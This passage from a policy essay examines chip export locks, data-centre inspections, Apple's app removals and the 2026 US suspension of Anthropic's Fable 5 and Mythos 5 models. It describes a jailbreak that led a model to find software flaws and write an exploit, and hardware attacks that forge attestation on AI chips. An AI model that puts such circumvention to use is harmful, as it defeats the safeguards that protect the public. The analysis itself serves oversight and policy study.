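None of these locks would help with chips that are already in use and work without a licence. CNAS suggests adding early versions of a licence to exported chips through firmware updates, but owners would have little reason to install the updates. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build its full design. A FlexHEG case could be fitted around an existing chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the case would take one to two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Unlocked chips will fall behind new ones, but the models that a given chip can run keep improving.

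Some chipmakers would stay outside the scheme. CNAS expects that a small group of allied countries could bring every cutting-edge AI chip into it, because they control the supply chain. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips. A licence requirement would also give buyers a new reason to prefer chips without one, and some of the forbidden work would move to Huawei's chips.

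The hardest problem is that a chip's owner has physical access to it. CNAS warned that the makers of today's protected areas do not usually design them to withstand a skilled attacker with such access. In October 2025 university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access. They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated server processors, and showed that such keys could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Someone with a stolen key can forge proof that a machine is running approved software.

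An iPad owner who used checkm8 also had physical access to the device, but little to gain from it. If a company had 10,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each, a refused licence would make $300 million of equipment useless, and a laboratory for breaking the lock would cost far less. Designers can raise that cost, for example with a case that destroys the chip if opened. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem.

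### Inspecting data centres

Advocates reply that the locks don't have to be perfect. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of chips in buildings that are few, large and hard to hide. CNAS argues that if inspectors can visit occasionally, a chip only has to show lasting signs that someone tampered with it, which is easier than preventing tampering.

Checking a small random sample of chips could be enough to detect a large forbidden training run. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips secretly uses 500 for such a run, an inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 500. The visit has to be a surprise, however, or the owner can move the evidence. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act on these grounds, because it asks only for "periodic" audits. According to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines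 attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia will also send its own inspectors to customers' sites, although it earns money from those customers.

Inspection works much less well against someone who only runs a model. If the owner used eight of the 10,000 chips for this, the number in a typical AI server, the same inspection would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to examine about 3,100 chips. Shavit's design deliberately leaves consumer devices alone, so it would not affect a model on a home computer. Controls on chips could make it harder for a company to train a dangerous new model in secret, but they would do little to stop someone from running one whose weights are already public.

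## Who holds the gatekeeper to account?

Anyone with the power to block harmful software can also block harmless software, for profit, for political reasons or on a government's orders. Lawsuits and European laws have limited how Apple uses that power. The US government has accepted far fewer limits in its dealings with AI companies, and in June 2026 it forced two models offline about a day after hearing of a possible problem.

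### Control from a distance

In his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It*, published two years before the iPad came out, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain contrasted personal computers, which run whatever their owners install, with "tethered appliances", which their makers still control after the sale. He expected malware to push people towards tethered appliances. He worried that if a maker can change a device remotely, a court or government can order the maker to change it.

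One of his examples was a 2006 patent case. A Texas court ordered the satellite TV company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in most of the video recorders already in customers' homes. An appeal put the order on hold, but EchoStar could have carried it out by sending a signal, whereas officials would have had to visit every house to disable ordinary video recorders.

### Apple's commission

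For most of the App Store's history, Apple has taken 30% of digital sales in apps, with a 15% rate for small developers since 2021. To protect this income, it required apps that sold digital goods to use its payment system, and for years it barred most of them from linking to cheaper offers elsewhere. App Review enforced these rules alongside the rules on malware. In June 2020 it held up a bug fix for Hey, an email app, because customers subscribed on the developer's website and Apple got no share. Apple relented after the developer added a free temporary account.

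Apple argues that the commission pays for its tools, distribution and review. But the judge in *Epic v. Apple* accepted evidence, which Apple disputed, that the store's operating margin was over 75%, so its costs would have been less than a quarter of its revenue. The profit motive partly benefits device owners, because people who trust the store buy more. It also gives Apple a reason to reject a safe app that lets customers pay somebody else.

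### Removals at governments' demand

In 2017 China demanded that Apple remove VPN apps, which people there use to get around censorship. Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 of them that year. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company would rather not have done so but follows the law wherever it does business. In July 2024 Apple removed about 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at the request of Russia's communications regulator.

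Some governments have had apps removed without citing a law that banned them. HKmap.live used reports from the public to show where police were during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Apple rejected the app, then approved it, then removed it in October, shortly after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper attacked the approval. Apple said people had used the app to ambush police and to commit crimes where there were no police. The developers said there was no evidence for this. iPhone owners could still open the map's website in a browser.

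The ICEBlock app let people in the United States report sightings of immigration agents. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had demanded its removal, and Apple removed it the same day, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. Eight days earlier a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that track agents. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared his app to maps that warn drivers of speed traps. He later sued the officials, not Apple. The First Amendment restricts government censorship but does not oblige Apple to carry an app, so officials may be able to get an app removed by persuading Apple even when they could not lawfully order its removal.

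Apple publishes a count of the apps it removes after government demands. In 2022 it removed 1,474 apps, 1,435 of them in China, where many were games without the required licence. The total is small for a store of about two million apps, but a puzzle game counts the same as a VPN that millions of people rely on. The count also excludes apps that developers never submitted because they expected Apple to reject them.

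### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The department used export controls, which treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

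The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a prompt jailbreak for Fable 5, the public version. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). President Trump reportedly approved the restriction himself (*Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

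Both sides' accounts give Anthropic less than a day's warning, but they disagree about how much. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the specific concern.

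Officials and Anthropic also disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials described the controls as a last resort. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not unlock the model's hacking abilities in general.

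Most of the public evidence supports Amodei, though much of it comes from his company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If that is right, attackers could have used other models for almost everything this jailbreak made possible, so taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

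Officials may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor did not know the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it. The administration was also losing trust in the company over Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

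Some critics saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the two were connected. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Without written reasons for the order, outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered.

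On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a list of known customers more than Anthropic's filters.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the department's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export either model. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government,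 according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its strongest models, help from its staff and computing power for government tests.

The order may not have been lawful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export laws for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated instead of waiting for a court to decide. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

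The Fable 5 case fits Zittrain's argument better than anything Apple has done. Unlike an app that Apple removes from its store, the model stopped working for everyone within five hours of the order. One British member of parliament said that UK hospitals were among those cut off. French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off, which an open-weight model would provide.

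### The unpublished framework

The US framework for reviewing models before release is supposed to make such emergencies rarer, but few people have read it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

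A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a start-up has to guess whether its model is covered. Even the companies at the meeting may not be sure which models are covered. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models need review.

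Some developers of open-weight models think their exemption from the framework could hurt them, because customers may prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. No public description of the framework mentions a way to appeal.

More than 25 organisations of the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, on the left, warns of a hypothetical case in which a president secretly gives one party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other.

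The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on its behalf that officials created the process without any legal authority. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, despite its September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

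Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's list of the withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. The list supports Sam Altman's statement, in a memo to OpenAI's staff, that the government would approve each customer.

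### The case for secrecy and speed

The government told Protect Democracy that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Both concerns are reasonable for some of the material. Spies could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to look for it. There are also good reasons to keep the test questions secret.

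The case for secrecy doesn't cover the whole framework. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it, and this wouldn't help a spy. China even publishes its pass marks for AI services.

The argument for speed is stronger. Ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and considers public comments, often takes a year or more, and AI companies release new models every few months. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June executive order for trying to bypass this process. But if a jailbreak really gave anyone the abilities of Mythos, even a week's delay could do serious harm. An official told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defences.

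### Remedies

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. Its position may be partly self-interested. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for developer licensing, which could hold back the open models they compete with. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

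Apple has already adopted several of the usual remedies, not always willingly.

| Remedy | What Apple does | Who made it do so |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Has published its review guidelines since 2010 | Nobody, though regulators were asking questions |
| Published statistics | Reports rejections, removals and appeals every year | US developers, in a 2021 legal settlement |
| Deadlines | Gives average review times but no guarantee | Nobody |
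| Written reasons | Tells developers which rule they broke | Its own policy at first, then EU law |
| Appeal | Runs its own appeals board; developers in the EU can also go to outside bodies | Its own policy, then EU law |
| Independent checks | Has an outside audit each year of whether it follows EU rules | EU law |
| More than one gatekeeper | Allows other app stores in some places | The EU, Japan and Brazil |

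Published criteria would have helped in June, because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. But Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain would write most of them.

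Officials can act quickly and still be subject to deadlines and appeals. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly and go promptly to court to ban a film. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Congress could apply the same idea to hosted models by letting officials suspend one immediately but requiring them to justify the order to a judge within seven days. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order by 19 June, a week before any customer got Mythos 5 back.

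An appeal is worth much less if the gatekeeper decides it. Developers won only 1.6% of their appeals to Apple against app removals in 2025. Apple may have been right in nearly all of these cases, but its own board's decisions can't prove that. The outside bodies in the EU are more independent, but their decisions don't bind Apple.

Independent testers could have settled June's main factual dispute, whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, but that department also issued the order. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can audit limits on how companies develop and release the strongest models. Outsiders could also audit the government's decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to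 move oversight to a civilian agency through a bill called the FRONTIER Act, so that the public can see and question that oversight.

Having several gatekeepers works best against the profit motive, because a developer who dislikes Apple's commission can use another store. It does less against a government, which can give the same order to every store in the country. It would still have made ICEBlock harder to suppress, since the Justice Department would have had to persuade several companies instead of one. Competition also helped in June, when Anthropic customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening. But people whom a provider has refused for good reason can switch just as easily.
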